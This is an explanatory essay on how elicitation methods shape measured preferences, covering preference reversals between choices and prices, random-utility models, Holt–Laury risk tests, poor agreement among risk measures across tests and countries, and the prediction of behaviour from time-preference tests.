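# How Reliable Preference Elicitation Is Across Decision Contexts and Populations

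## What preference elicitation measures, and why the method can change the answer

Preference elicitation means asking people or AI systems to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them, in order to learn what they prefer. Economists use it to estimate how much risk people will bear, health agencies use it to put values on states of illness, and AI developers use it to train systems on human judgements. They usually then fit a model to the answers and use it to predict what the respondents would choose or to decide on their behalf. The elicitation protocol is the exact procedure, which covers the question format, wording, order, permitted answers, and any payment that depends on the answers. Two protocols that should give the same answer often don't, and much of the research on preference elicitation is about why.

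The best-studied case involves two bets. The safer one, called the P-bet (for probability), gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The riskier one, called the $-bet, gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same, at $3.86 and $3.85. Many people who have to pick one to play pick the P-bet, but when they later name a selling price for each, they often ask more for the $-bet. Researchers call this conflict between choices and prices a preference reversal.

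### The first experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic, psychologists at the Oregon Research Institute, set out to produce this pattern deliberately. Their earlier work had suggested that people choose between gambles mainly by looking at the probabilities, but price gambles mainly by looking at the amounts. If so, when one bet offers a better chance of winning and the other a larger prize, people should choose the first but put a higher price on the second. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reported three experiments testing this prediction.

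In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between bets in pairs, spent about an hour on other work, and then gave a minimum selling price for each bet on its own. They did not play any of the bets. In every pair where they had chosen the P-bet, 127 of the students put a higher price on the $-bet. The opposite inconsistency, choosing the $-bet and then pricing the P-bet higher, was rare, and 144 students never showed it. The students were not indifferent between the bets. On a scale from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), those who chose the P-bet rated the strength of their preference at an average of 3.10 when their prices later reversed the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

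In the second experiment, the researchers asked students for the highest price they would pay to play each bet. Buying prices run lower than selling prices, and reversals became less common, though 46 of the 66 students still reversed more often in the predicted direction than in the other. The 49 pairs of bets varied enough to show which features affected prices and which affected choices. The larger the $-bet's prize was relative to the P-bet's, the more students priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55 across pairs), but the relative size of the prize was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). Differences in the amount to lose correlated at 0.82 with choices but had no differential effect on prices.

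The third experiment had only 14 participants, but they played for money. They faced the two bets described above, with the amounts in points (400 and 100, 1,600 and 150) that converted to cash at the end. Each participant saw every pair three times, was reminded of his earlier answers before the last round, and knew that the last answer was binding. The selling prices were also binding, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. The participant names a price, and a random device then generates an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, he sells at the offer; otherwise he plays the bet. A participant gains nothing by overstating his price under these rules. If he values a bet at $3 but asks for $5, and the offer is $4, he ends up with a bet he values at $3 instead of $4 in cash. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once.

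The experimenter then tried to persuade those eleven to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter walked them through a "money pump", in which he sells them the $-bet at their own high price, swaps it for the P-bet they say they would rather play, buys the P-bet back at their own lower price, keeps the difference in points, and starts again. Two refused to change anything and insisted their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

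Random mistakes are the obvious alternative explanation, and Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what mistakes alone would produce. Suppose that people truly prefer the P-bet with probability p, and that they report the opposite of their true preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. Write a for the share of answers in which the P-bet comes out ahead on both tasks, d for the share in which the $-bet does, b for the share of predicted reversals and c for the share of opposite ones. Then r and s cancel, leaving

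p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459, so the right-hand side is about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half, so no value of p fits. The other two experiments also give figures above 0.25. These results rule out errors that are equally likely whichever bet a person truly prefers. Researchers later disputed whether pricing errors are equally likely in this way.

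### A casino, and stronger incentives

Because students might treat small or imaginary stakes as a game, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) moved the experiment to the balcony of the Four Queens casino in downtown Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran it for ten weeks. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* describes 53 completed games by 44 volunteers, seven of whom worked as dealers. The players staked their own money, mostly at 5 or 10 cents a chip, and their results ranged from a loss of $82.75 to a gain of $83.50. On the favourable bets, they chose the P-bet 229 times but later priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those cases.

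The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which were mirror images of the favourable ones and which players would pay to avoid. These bets helped test a rival explanation for the reversals, that players overprice attractive bets because they enjoy gambling or think a high asking price is good bargaining, and that the $-bet gives them more room to do so. With unattractive bets, the same habits would work against the predicted reversal, but it still appeared. Players chose the $-bet 112 times, and in 85 of those cases they priced it as the worse of the two. The evidence from these bets is somewhat weaker because the researchers had to drop 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly where a player had treated one bet of the pair as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid.

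| Experiment | Price asked | Stakes | P-bet chosen, $-bet priced higher | $-bet chosen, P-bet priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, first | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, second | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, third | selling | real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | selling | real | 81% | 10% |

*Each percentage is a share of the occasions on which people had chosen the bet named first.*

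Preference reversals mattered more to economists than to psychologists, because standard theories of choice do not allow one person to hold both rankings. David Grether and Charles Plott tested the effect in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or at least shrink it, according to Loomes and Pogrebna's *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), but it persisted. Grether and Plott even observed more reversals with incentives than without. That finding needs more caution than the persistence itself, because reversal rates can change with the amount of random error as well as with the strength of a bias.

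Markets seem to reduce preference reversals more than incentives alone do. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) varied payment, repetition and feedback in paired market and non-market settings, and Collins and James (2015) credit Grether and Cox with reducing how often reversals occur. The result is useful for understanding traders who get many rounds of feedback, but less reassuring about surveys, where most people answer an unfamiliar question once and never learn how their choice turned out.

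### Why a price favours the larger prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is based on how people reach each answer. People pricing an attractive bet start with the amount they could win, because it is already in dollars, like the price they have to give. They then adjust downward for the chance of not winning and for the possible loss. Probabilities do not convert easily into dollars, so the adjustment is crude and usually too small.

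Starting from the prize and adjusting downward causes little error with the P-bet, because the prize is $4, a win is nearly certain, and a small reduction lands close to the expected value of $3.86. With the $-bet, the person starts at $16 and would have to come down by about three quarters. If he only halves it, his price is $8, more than twice what the bet returns on average. One participant in the third experiment defended his price for a $-bet by saying that it was less than half of the 900 points he could win. His chance of winning was 7 in 36, and the expected value was 135 points. When the experimenter pointed out the odds, he replied that he had looked at them while choosing but had been thinking about the points while bidding.

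A choice between two bets offers no such starting point. People can compare one probability with the other and one prize with the other, and the P-bet's near-certain win stands out. Psychologists use the term scale compatibility for the general idea that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. In the casino paper, Lichtenstein and Slovic guessed that this would also happen elsewhere, such as when a used-car buyer relies too heavily on the asking price in making a counter-offer, or when a jury relies on the sum the plaintiff demanded. The casino data do not test these guesses.

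This explanation implies that the prices are wrong, particularly the $-bet's. But a person might instead accurately report preferences that run in a circle, preferring the $-bet to some sum of cash, the cash to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. Some theories of choice allow this. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman (1990) distinguished these possibilities by adding a sure sum as a third option. Suppose someone chose the P-bet, priced the $-bet at $7 and the P-bet at $3.50, and now has to choose between each bet and $5 in cash. If she takes the cash over the $-bet, her price of $7 was too high by the standard of her own choices. If she takes the P-bet over the cash, her price of $3.50 was too low. If she takes the $-bet over the cash and the cash over the P-bet, both prices were accurate and her preferences are circular. According to Loomes and Pogrebna's summary of the results,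 overpriced $-bets were the main cause, underpriced P-bets contributed, and circular preferences accounted for perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the effect.

### Imprecise preferences and the pricing mechanism

Many people don't have a definite view of each bet, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do and that the pricing task distorts it. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna describe, one man could accept or refuse a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize that varied from 5 to 16 cents. He always refused at 5 or 7 cents and always accepted at 16 cents. For prizes in between, he accepted the same gamble on some days and refused it on others.

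Imprecision of this kind can produce lopsided errors. Suppose one bet offers a 70 per cent chance of £15 and another, the $-bet, offers a 30 per cent chance of £40. Nobody could sensibly price the first above £15, but any price up to £40 for the $-bet is at least possible. Someone with only a vague idea of what the bets are worth therefore has much more room to name a high figure for the $-bet, and their errors will tend to favour it. The 1971 calculation cannot rule this out, because it assumed that pricing errors were equally likely in either direction. Butler and Loomes (2007), in *Imprecision as an Account of the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, measured people's imprecision and tested how far it could explain reversals, including those of the opposite form.

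The opposite form appears when people price bets in probabilities instead of money, by stating what chance of winning some fixed large prize would be exactly as good as the bet. Sensible answers can go up to 30 per cent for the 30 per cent bet and 70 per cent for the 70 per cent bet. The 70 per cent bet now has more room for error, so vague preferences should favour the P-bet. Collins and James used a probability response of this kind and found that the change of response, together with random variation in choice, could account for reversals. Scale compatibility predicts the same switch, since an answer in probabilities should give the probabilities more weight, so the switch does not help tell the theories apart.

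Asking people where they are unsure measures imprecision more directly. Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer (2015), in *On preference imprecision*, gave participants a lottery and a list of sure sums rising in steps of 50 pence. On each line participants could mark that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. For a 60 per cent chance of £35 and a 40 per cent chance of £17, a person might be sure of wanting the lottery up to £23, unsure from £23.50 to £26.50, and sure of wanting the money from £27. The width of these ranges varied sensibly from lottery to lottery, showed no systematic change with repetition, and was correlated with the variability of a person's prices. But wider ranges had little association with the departures from standard theory that Cubitt and colleagues examined. This counts against imprecision as a general explanation of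 odd choices, but it leaves Butler and Loomes's narrower claim open because those departures were not preference reversals.

Other critics have blamed the pricing mechanism. The proof that truthful pricing is the best strategy under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak rules assumes that people treat a lottery over lotteries as expected utility theory prescribes, and some people may not. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman avoided part of this objection with a simpler scheme, which drew a pair of bets at random and gave participants an even chance of playing the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher. Loomes and Pogrebna point out that, because only the order of the two prices mattered, participants had no incentive to get the size of each price right, which makes it hard to say that a price was "too high". The study also used a few preset sure sums, so it could have missed circular preferences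 that would appear only with other sums.

Loomes and Pogrebna's design largely meets these objections. In their first experiment, 101 people made repeated choices involving a 30 per cent chance of £40 (the $-bet) and a 70 per cent chance of £15 (the P-bet). They chose between each bet and nine sure sums, from £4 to £12, four times each, with the repetitions well spread out among other questions. The researchers inferred a price for each bet, rather than asking people to name one, by finding the sum at which a person would take the bet about half the time. People chose the P-bet in just over 83 per cent of direct comparisons, and the inferred prices agreed, with a median of a little over £9 for the P-bet and £7 for the $-bet. Only 10 of the 101 people usually chose one bet but had a higher inferred price for the other, and another 10 were tied on one measure or the other.

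In a second experiment, people also priced bets directly, under a standard incentive mechanism. The prices inferred from their repeated choices produced few reversals, while the prices they named produced the familiar pattern strongly. Imprecision alone does not easily explain this difference, since the same people, with the same imprecise preferences, produced both sets of prices. Loomes and Pogrebna also show that noise can mislead. They imagine 100 people with identical, perfectly orderly but imprecise preferences, who each compare the two bets with a single badly placed sure sum. By chance, about 12 of them would appear to have circular preferences in the classic direction and about 3 in the other, and a standard statistical test would classify the difference as a real effect. So imprecision probably explains some of the apparent circularity in earlier studies and part of the asymmetry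 in prices, but most of the reversal seems to come from the act of naming a price. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people overvalued every bet when they priced it, whereas Tversky and his colleagues had found a mixture of over- and undervaluing, so the exact form of the distortion remains unsettled.

### What the answers measure

The results of these experiments contradict procedure invariance, the assumption that equivalent ways of asking produce the same preference order. Anyone who asks for prices to predict choices, or asks for choices to predict prices, relies on this assumption.

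Its failure led psychologists to a different view of preferences. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, and asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures order the options differently. Constructed preferences depend partly on cues in the question. Simon et al. (2008) repeat a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology.

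Still, the people in Loomes and Pogrebna's first experiment did not make up their answers from nothing. As the sure sum rose from £4 to £12, the share who took the $-bet instead fell at every step, from 79 per cent to 9 per cent. The man in the 1951 experiment had no trouble with the very good and very bad gambles. These results suggest that people have fairly firm preferences on the easy questions and work out the rest as they go. The elicitation protocol has the most influence when the options are close or hard to compare, and those are often the questions researchers most want answered.

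In psychological measurement, reliability is how consistently a procedure gives the same answer when repeated, and validity is how far the answers reflect the preference they are supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable, but weighing yourself again won't reveal the error.

Prices for bets can be reliable without being a valid measure of preference. Loomes and Pogrebna found that responses were highly regular within the choice tasks and within the valuation tasks, but that the two kinds of task disagreed. A researcher who used only prices could have repeated the exercise, found the same pattern and concluded that most people prefer the $-bet, while equally steady evidence from choices would have supported the opposite conclusion. The two methods cannot both be valid measures of a single preference order. Finding this disagreement requires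 a second method, because repeating the first tests only its reliability.

It is harder to say whether choices or prices are the valid measure. Tversky and his colleagues treated choices as the standard and called the prices wrong. Later work gives this some support, since it found that people's choices agreed well with one another, but such agreement is a kind of reliability and doesn't establish validity. For predicting what people will ask when they sell something, their stated selling prices may be the better guide, even with their distortion. It seems safer to call an answer valid for a particular use than valid in general.

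### From answers to a model

Researchers distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what someone reports in a survey or an imaginary choice. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice with real consequences, such as a purchase. Revealed preferences are attractive because a survey answer usually commits the respondent to nothing, but many of the things that governments want to value have no market. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that if people's stated willingness to pay for environmental goods behaves like the price of a $-bet, cost–benefit analysis could favour projects that the same citizens would reject in a direct choice. Real consequences don't fully solve the problem either. In the casino, the players' chosen bets and selling prices both determined what happened to their money, but still implied different preferences.

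Whatever the source, a list of answers covers only the questions that somebody asked. To say anything about new ones a researcher needs a model, and for comparisons between two options the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It belongs to a family called random-utility models, in which every option has a score and people are more likely to choose an option the further its score lies above the alternative's. If A has the score u_A and B has the score u_B, the probability that a person picks A is

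P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

If A and B have equal scores, the probability of choosing A is one half. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 per cent, and with a gap of 3 it is about 95 per cent. To fit the model, a researcher looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Developers who train chatbots on people's comparisons of answers commonly use the same formula. Only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The gaps also mix strength of preference with consistency. If two people agree on which option is better but one answers more erratically, the model gives that person smaller gaps.

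The casino results show how such a model's scores can change with the protocol, even when the players and bets stay the same. If the ten favourable pairs are treated as a single pair, players chose the P-bet 229 times out of 484, which gives the $-bet a lead of only 0.11 in score, close to a tie. They priced the P-bet higher only 69 times out of 484, and putting those price comparisons into the same formula raises the $-bet's lead to 1.79. Each set of scores reproduces its own data exactly, so a researcher with only one set would see no sign of a problem.

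The formula assumes that each option has one score, regardless of which options it is compared with or how the question is asked. Preference reversals violate this assumption, and so would circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A), because A would need a higher score than itself. The formula also assumes that errors depend only on the difference between the two scores, so easy and hard comparisons should produce the same proportion of mistakes when that difference is the same.

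Loomes and Pogrebna's choice data allow a rough check of both. Against a sure £4, people took the P-bet 92 per cent of the time and the $-bet 79 per cent of the time. The formula then implies that people should choose the P-bet over the $-bet about 76 per cent of the time. The same calculation with a sure £12 (13 and 9 per cent) implies about 61 per cent. The two predictions should agree but don't, and the observed figure of just over 83 per cent is higher than either. Part of the discrepancy must come from pooling 101 people with different tastes, which would make the formula fail for the group even if it held for each person. Part may come from the $-bet being harder to weigh against cash, as the work on imprecision suggests. The model gets the order right here, which is enough for many purposes, but the sizes of the gaps are less reliable.

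Pooling people from different groups raises another problem. A question has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in every group. Suppose students in two countries answer on the four-point scale from the first experiment of 1971 and prefer the P-bet equally strongly, but those in one country avoid the ends of any scale out of politeness. That country's average will be lower, and a researcher who compares the two averages will report a difference in preference when the students differ only in how they use the scale.

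## Tests of risk attitude used with other methods and in other countries

Economists often want to use lottery experiments to estimate a number for how much risk a person will bear, which they can use to predict other decisions, such as how much insurance to buy. If procedure invariance held, any well-designed test would give about the same number for the same person, but preference reversals are one reason to doubt that. Researchers have checked whether it holds by giving the same people many different tests, and by using tests developed with students in rich countries in much poorer places.

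### The Holt–Laury price list

Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, gave participants a list of ten choices between two lotteries, and many researchers have used versions of it since. Option A pays either $2.00 or $1.60, and Option B, which is riskier, pays either $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have the same chance of paying their higher amount, and that chance rises by 10 percentage points per row, from 10% in the first row to 100% in the tenth. Participants choose A or B in every row, and the experimenter then picks one row at random and plays the chosen lottery for money.

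In the first row, A is worth $1.17 more than B on average, so only someone who strongly prefers risk would choose B. A's advantage shrinks to 16 cents in row 4, and from row 5 onwards B is worth more. Someone who cares only about average winnings therefore chooses A four times and then switches to B, while a more cautious person switches later.

To turn the switching row into a measure of risk aversion, Holt and Laury assume a formula for how much a sum of money x is worth to a person:

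u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r).

Here r is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A person with an r of 0 is neutral towards risk. The higher r is, the less value each extra dollar adds and the more the person dislikes risk. When r is 0.5, the value of a sum is proportional to its square root. In row 6, A is worth 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60, or 1.35, and B is worth 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10, or 1.30, so the person still chooses A. In row 7, A is worth 1.37 and B is worth 1.47, so the person switches to B. The same calculation in reverse gives a range of r for each switching row.

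| Safe choices | First risky choice | Range of r | Share of people, low stakes | Share of people, stakes 20 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | row 1 or 2 | below −0.95 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | row 3 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | row 4 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 4% |
| 4 | row 5 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | row 6 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | row 7 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | row 8 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
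| 8 | row 9 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | row 10 or never | above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

*Both sets of stakes were real money.*

The formula implies that multiplying every prize by 20 should not change anyone's switching row, because the multiplier cancels out of the comparison between A and B. Holt and Laury tested this and found that people became more cautious. At low stakes, 66 per cent made more than four safe choices, and at the higher stakes 81 per cent did. Imaginary prizes of the same size had no such effect (56 per cent). A value of r from two-dollar lotteries is therefore a poor guide to decisions about larger sums, and hypothetical questions about large sums may understate how cautious people would be.

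The list also has a built-in check on whether people understand it. Write p for the chance of the higher amount. The advantage of B over A is

p[u(3.85) − u(2.00)] − (1 − p)[u(1.60) − u(0.10)].

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, so B's advantage grows with every row. Someone who has switched to B has no reason to switch back to A in a later row, whatever their attitude to risk. The tenth row is a simpler check, because B pays $3.85 for certain and A pays $2.00 for certain. Option A is dominated, meaning it is worse whatever happens, and a person who chooses it has probably misread the task.

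In the first low-stakes round, 28 of the 212 participants switched back from B to A, and in the last round 14 did. Most of them still had a clear dividing line between a run of As and a run of Bs, with one or two stray answers on either side. A switch back near that line may only mean that the person found the two lotteries about equally good. That explanation is less plausible when the switches are scattered over the whole list. Multiple switching also depends on what changes from row to row. Bruner found that 2.83 per cent of participants switched from safe to risky more than once when the probabilities changed, and 9.43 per cent when the rewards did.

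Holt and Laury counted safe choices even for people who switched back, and their results barely changed when they left those people out. This method is harmless when people make only a few errors, but someone who tossed a coin in every row would make five safe choices on average, which counts as slightly risk averse. According to the meta-analysis *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), random answers push the score the opposite way in most other tests, making people look more willing to take risks than they are. So if one group finds a test harder than another does, its extra errors can be mistaken for a different attitude to risk.

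### The same people, several tests

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin six tests with real money at stake. Four were a Holt–Laury list, a second set of price lists, a series of lotteries that adapted to earlier answers, and a task about gambles drawn as grids of black and white marbles. In the balloon task, participants earned money for each pump of a balloon on a screen and lost it if the balloon burst. In the card task, they turned over cards for money until they chose to stop or hit a card that cost them money.

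Estimates of how much risk people like varied from test to test. Compared with someone who maximises average winnings, no participants were risk seeking in the balloon task, while 79 per cent were in the card task. About 88 per cent counted as risk averse in at least one test and risk seeking in at least one other. People's ranks also varied between tests, with correlations from 0.06 to 0.34. Had the ranks been stable, the tests could still have been useful for comparing people. The highest correlation was between the Holt–Laury list and the other price lists, which look much like it, and the lowest was between the Holt–Laury list and the card task.

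Pedroni and colleagues also asked whether people valued losses or probabilities in a stable way that the raw scores concealed. They fitted prospect theory, a model of choice in which losses can weigh more heavily than gains, to three of the tests. The typical participant weighed a loss about one and a half times as heavily as an equal gain in the two lottery tests, but less than half as heavily in the card task. Each participant's parameters hardly correlated from test to test. When prospect theory was compared with expected utility and random choice, the same model fitted best in all three tests for only 17 per cent of participants. Skill with numbers did not account for the inconsistency. Pedroni and colleagues suggest that each test leads people to decide in a different way, and that people construct their preferences as they decide.

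Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, analysed 39 measures from the same 1,507 people, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Twenty-two were questionnaire self-reports of willingness to take risks, nine came from behavioural tasks such as lotteries, and eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The average correlation was 0.20 between pairs of self-reports, 0.08 between pairs of behavioural measures, and 0.06 between self-reports and behavioural measures.

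Lottery tasks have a better reputation among economists than self-reports because people's answers affect how much money they receive. But in Frey and colleagues' study, behavioural measures such as lottery tasks were less repeatable. When 109 of the participants came back after six months, their self-reports correlated with their earlier ones at 0.68 on average, and their behavioural measures at 0.46. Frey and colleagues also extracted a general factor, a single score that captures what many measures have in common. Scores on this factor six months apart correlated at 0.85, but the behavioural measures contributed almost nothing to it.

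One group of young adults in two German-speaking cities is a narrow basis for a general claim. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 57 samples with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. They estimated average reliability, where 1 means that differences between people's scores contain no random error, at 0.61 for self-reported willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often people do risky things, and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Correlations averaged 0.41 between self-reports and 0.20 between behavioural tasks, and were around 0.1 or lower between measures of different types.

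### How much of the disagreement is noise

Unreliable tests cannot agree closely even when they measure exactly the same thing, because the random error in each score is unrelated to anything in the other. The attenuation formula puts a number on this:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second).

Since a true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation between two tests is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5, a perfect true correlation would be observed as 0.5. Dividing an observed correlation by this maximum gives an estimate of how well the tests would agree without random error. The table below shows these estimates, calculated from the averages from the two studies.

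| Source of the averages | Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Ceiling | Correlation without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and colleagues | two self-reports | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Frey and colleagues | two behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Frey and colleagues | self-report and task | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | two self-reports | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Bagaïni and colleagues | two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
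| Bagaïni and colleagues | self-report and task | about 0.1 | 0.39 | about 0.26 |

The gap between self-reports and behavioural tasks remains after the correction in both datasets. Noise exaggerates the gap, but even error-free versions of these measures would apparently have little in common. Frey and colleagues corrected each correlation separately and also found that the gap remained.

Pairs of behavioural tasks seem to measure mostly different things in the Basel and Berlin data, but mostly the same thing, very imprecisely, in the meta-analysis. The choice of tasks may partly explain the difference. Frey and colleagues deliberately mixed lotteries with balloon and card tasks and a traffic test, while most of the tasks in the meta-analysis concern investment, gambling and insurance. People are more likely to make decisions in the same way when tasks are similar.

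The 0.80 is also less certain than the other figures, because with a ceiling of only 0.25, an error of 0.05 in the observed correlation changes the corrected one by 0.20. Frey and colleagues cite a recommendation to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7, and few behavioural tasks come near that. Applying the formula to averages can also mislead, because it is meant for a particular pair of tests. If people's attitudes really changed over the six months, the retest figures understate reliability and the corrected correlations from Basel and Berlin are too high.

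Bagaïni and colleagues examined what distinguishes pairs of measures that agree from pairs that don't. Whether the two measures covered the same area of life, such as health or investment, accounted for 11.2 per cent of the variation in their correlations, and whether they were of the same type accounted for 7.5 per cent. Their reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent. They conclude that poor reliability is not the main reason for the disagreement. That seems right for questionnaires, but behavioural tasks are rare in their data (1,674 of the 74,264 retest correlations), so the result is weaker evidence about lotteries.

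### Rural Senegal and Nairobi

Most of these participants could at least read a table of probabilities. Charness and colleagues (2013) describe a trade-off in choosing a test, since more elaborate methods require more understanding and mathematical skill, and the results may mean little if participants lack them. This matters most in rural areas of poor countries, because development economists use risk tests there to study how people borrow, insure and farm.

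In *Comprehension and risk elicitation in the field*, Charness and Viceisza (2011) tried three methods with villagers in Senegal: the Holt–Laury list, a version of Gneezy and Potters' betting task, and a self-rating of willingness to take risks, with no money involved. In the betting task, people decide how much of a sum of money to bet on a single gamble that pays well on average. Few villagers understood the Holt–Laury list well, and Charness and Viceisza thought the pattern of self-ratings was unlikely to be accurate. The betting task gave results much like those of earlier studies elsewhere, although the villagers took less risk. Another version of the paper reports that the betting task had substantially more predictive power than the Holt–Laury list.

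Rates of visibly inconsistent answers are not enough to compare these methods. A person can give contradictory answers on a ten-row list but not in a single decision about how much to bet, so a villager who picked an amount at random would look as sensible as one who had thought about it. Predictive power is better evidence for the simple task, because random answers could not produce it.

*Using Survey Questions to Measure Preferences* (Bauer, Chytilová and Miguel, 2020) tests the questions of the Global Preferences Survey, which researchers have put to representative samples in more than seventy countries. For each preference, the survey combines a hypothetical version of an experimental task with a self-rating. Its designers had validated both kinds of question against the choices University of Bonn students made for real money. Bauer and colleagues repeated the validation with 123 residents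 of Kibera, a poor neighbourhood of Nairobi, Kenya, who earned about $3 a day on average. More than half were unemployed, and about 30 per cent had never attended secondary school.

Participants came twice, a week apart. They answered the survey on one visit and made the real choices on the other, in random order. The real test of risk was a price list with 21 choices between a lottery and a rising sure sum. The hypothetical version had five such choices, each depending on the previous answer. For the self-rating, participants rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10.

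The hypothetical choices correlated with the real ones at 0.25 and the self-rating at −0.02, compared with 0.34 and 0.35 in Bonn. Other preferences showed the same contrast. For patience, the correlation was 0.40 for the hypothetical question and 0.06 for the self-rating. None of the 16 correlations for self-ratings, which also covered altruism, reciprocity and spite, was above 0.15.

Noise in the real choices cannot be the whole explanation, because those choices correlated with the hypothetical ones. But both sets of choices used a list of lotteries, so some of the correlation may come from people handling the list the same way twice. Bauer and colleagues found that the self-ratings predicted no better among people with above-median schooling, which counts against education as the main cause. They also considered that people in Kibera may understand the words differently, or may describe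 themselves in the way they think others approve of, but the study could not separate these possibilities.

If the self-rating measures something different in Nairobi, it lacks measurement invariance, and average ratings in Kenya and Germany are not comparable. But the contrast with Bonn may exaggerate the problem, because Bonn may be the unusual result. In Basel and Berlin, the average correlation between self-reports and behavioural tasks was only 0.06, well within the margin of error for Nairobi (−0.20 to 0.16). Bauer and colleagues also mention a comparison of 30 countries in which self-ratings correlated positively with real choices in most places, though the strength of the correlation varied widely. Their Nairobi result therefore does not justify rejecting self-ratings in all poor countries.

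### Different domains or poor tests

One explanation for this disagreement is that people do not have a single attitude to risk. A rock climber may insure her house against everything, and her choices in a lottery over small sums would then be a poor guide to the risks she takes when climbing. Another explanation is that people do have a general attitude to risk but the tests are bad at detecting it. Researchers who accept the first explanation should match the test to the decision they are studying, while those who accept the second should look for a better test.

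There is good evidence that risk attitude varies by domain. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's scores on choice tasks were reliable and stable, and correlated well with the financial decisions they reported, but were largely unrelated to their decisions in other areas. In the meta-analysis, measures from the same domain agreed more with each other than measures from different domains did. Frey and colleagues found separate factors for health, finance, recreation, traffic and work, in addition to the general factor.

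Still, differences between domains cannot explain why the six tests in Basel and Berlin disagreed. All six involved money, and Pedroni and colleagues left out any story about investment or medicine that might have changed how people thought about the choices. If people had a stable attitude to risk in each domain and the tests measured it well, the six tests should have agreed.

The evidence for a general attitude to risk comes mostly from self-reports. Frey and colleagues' general factor covered questions about very different activities, yet it accounted for 61 per cent of the variation their model explained. The model explained only 31 per cent of all the variation, so the general factor accounted for about 19 per cent of the total. Self-reports might also agree because people have a fixed picture of themselves, accurate or not. Frey and colleagues answer this objection with research on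 impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by others who knew them. Behavioural tasks correlated with those descriptions at only about 0.1.

Differences in domain probably explain part of the disagreement among questionnaires, but the low agreement between monetary tasks seems to come more from the tasks themselves, which are noisy and lead people to decide in different ways. Small payments could also contribute if they fail to engage people. Stronger evidence would come from giving people several kinds of test about one domain and then observing what they do in it. Bagaïni and colleagues found few studies that compare risk measures with real outcomes, and suggest using records such as hospital visits, share portfolios and arrests.

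### Predicting behaviour from time preferences

Research on time preferences has gone further in linking test results to behaviour. A time-preference test measures patience, typically by offering a choice between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. In theory, impatient people should smoke more, save less and run up more debt, and many studies have found such links. Arfer and Luhmann (2017), in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control*, argue that studies claiming to predict behaviour had generally measured only association.

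If 15 per cent of patient people and 25 per cent of impatient people smoked, the difference would be statistically significant in a large sample. But the best guess for each person would still be that they don't smoke, whatever their test score. Studies of association also tend to overstate how well the test predicts, because they fit a model to a set of people and then judge it on the same people, so some of its apparent accuracy comes from chance patterns in that sample. Arfer and Luhmann instead used cross-validation, which fits the model on some people and tests its predictions on others.

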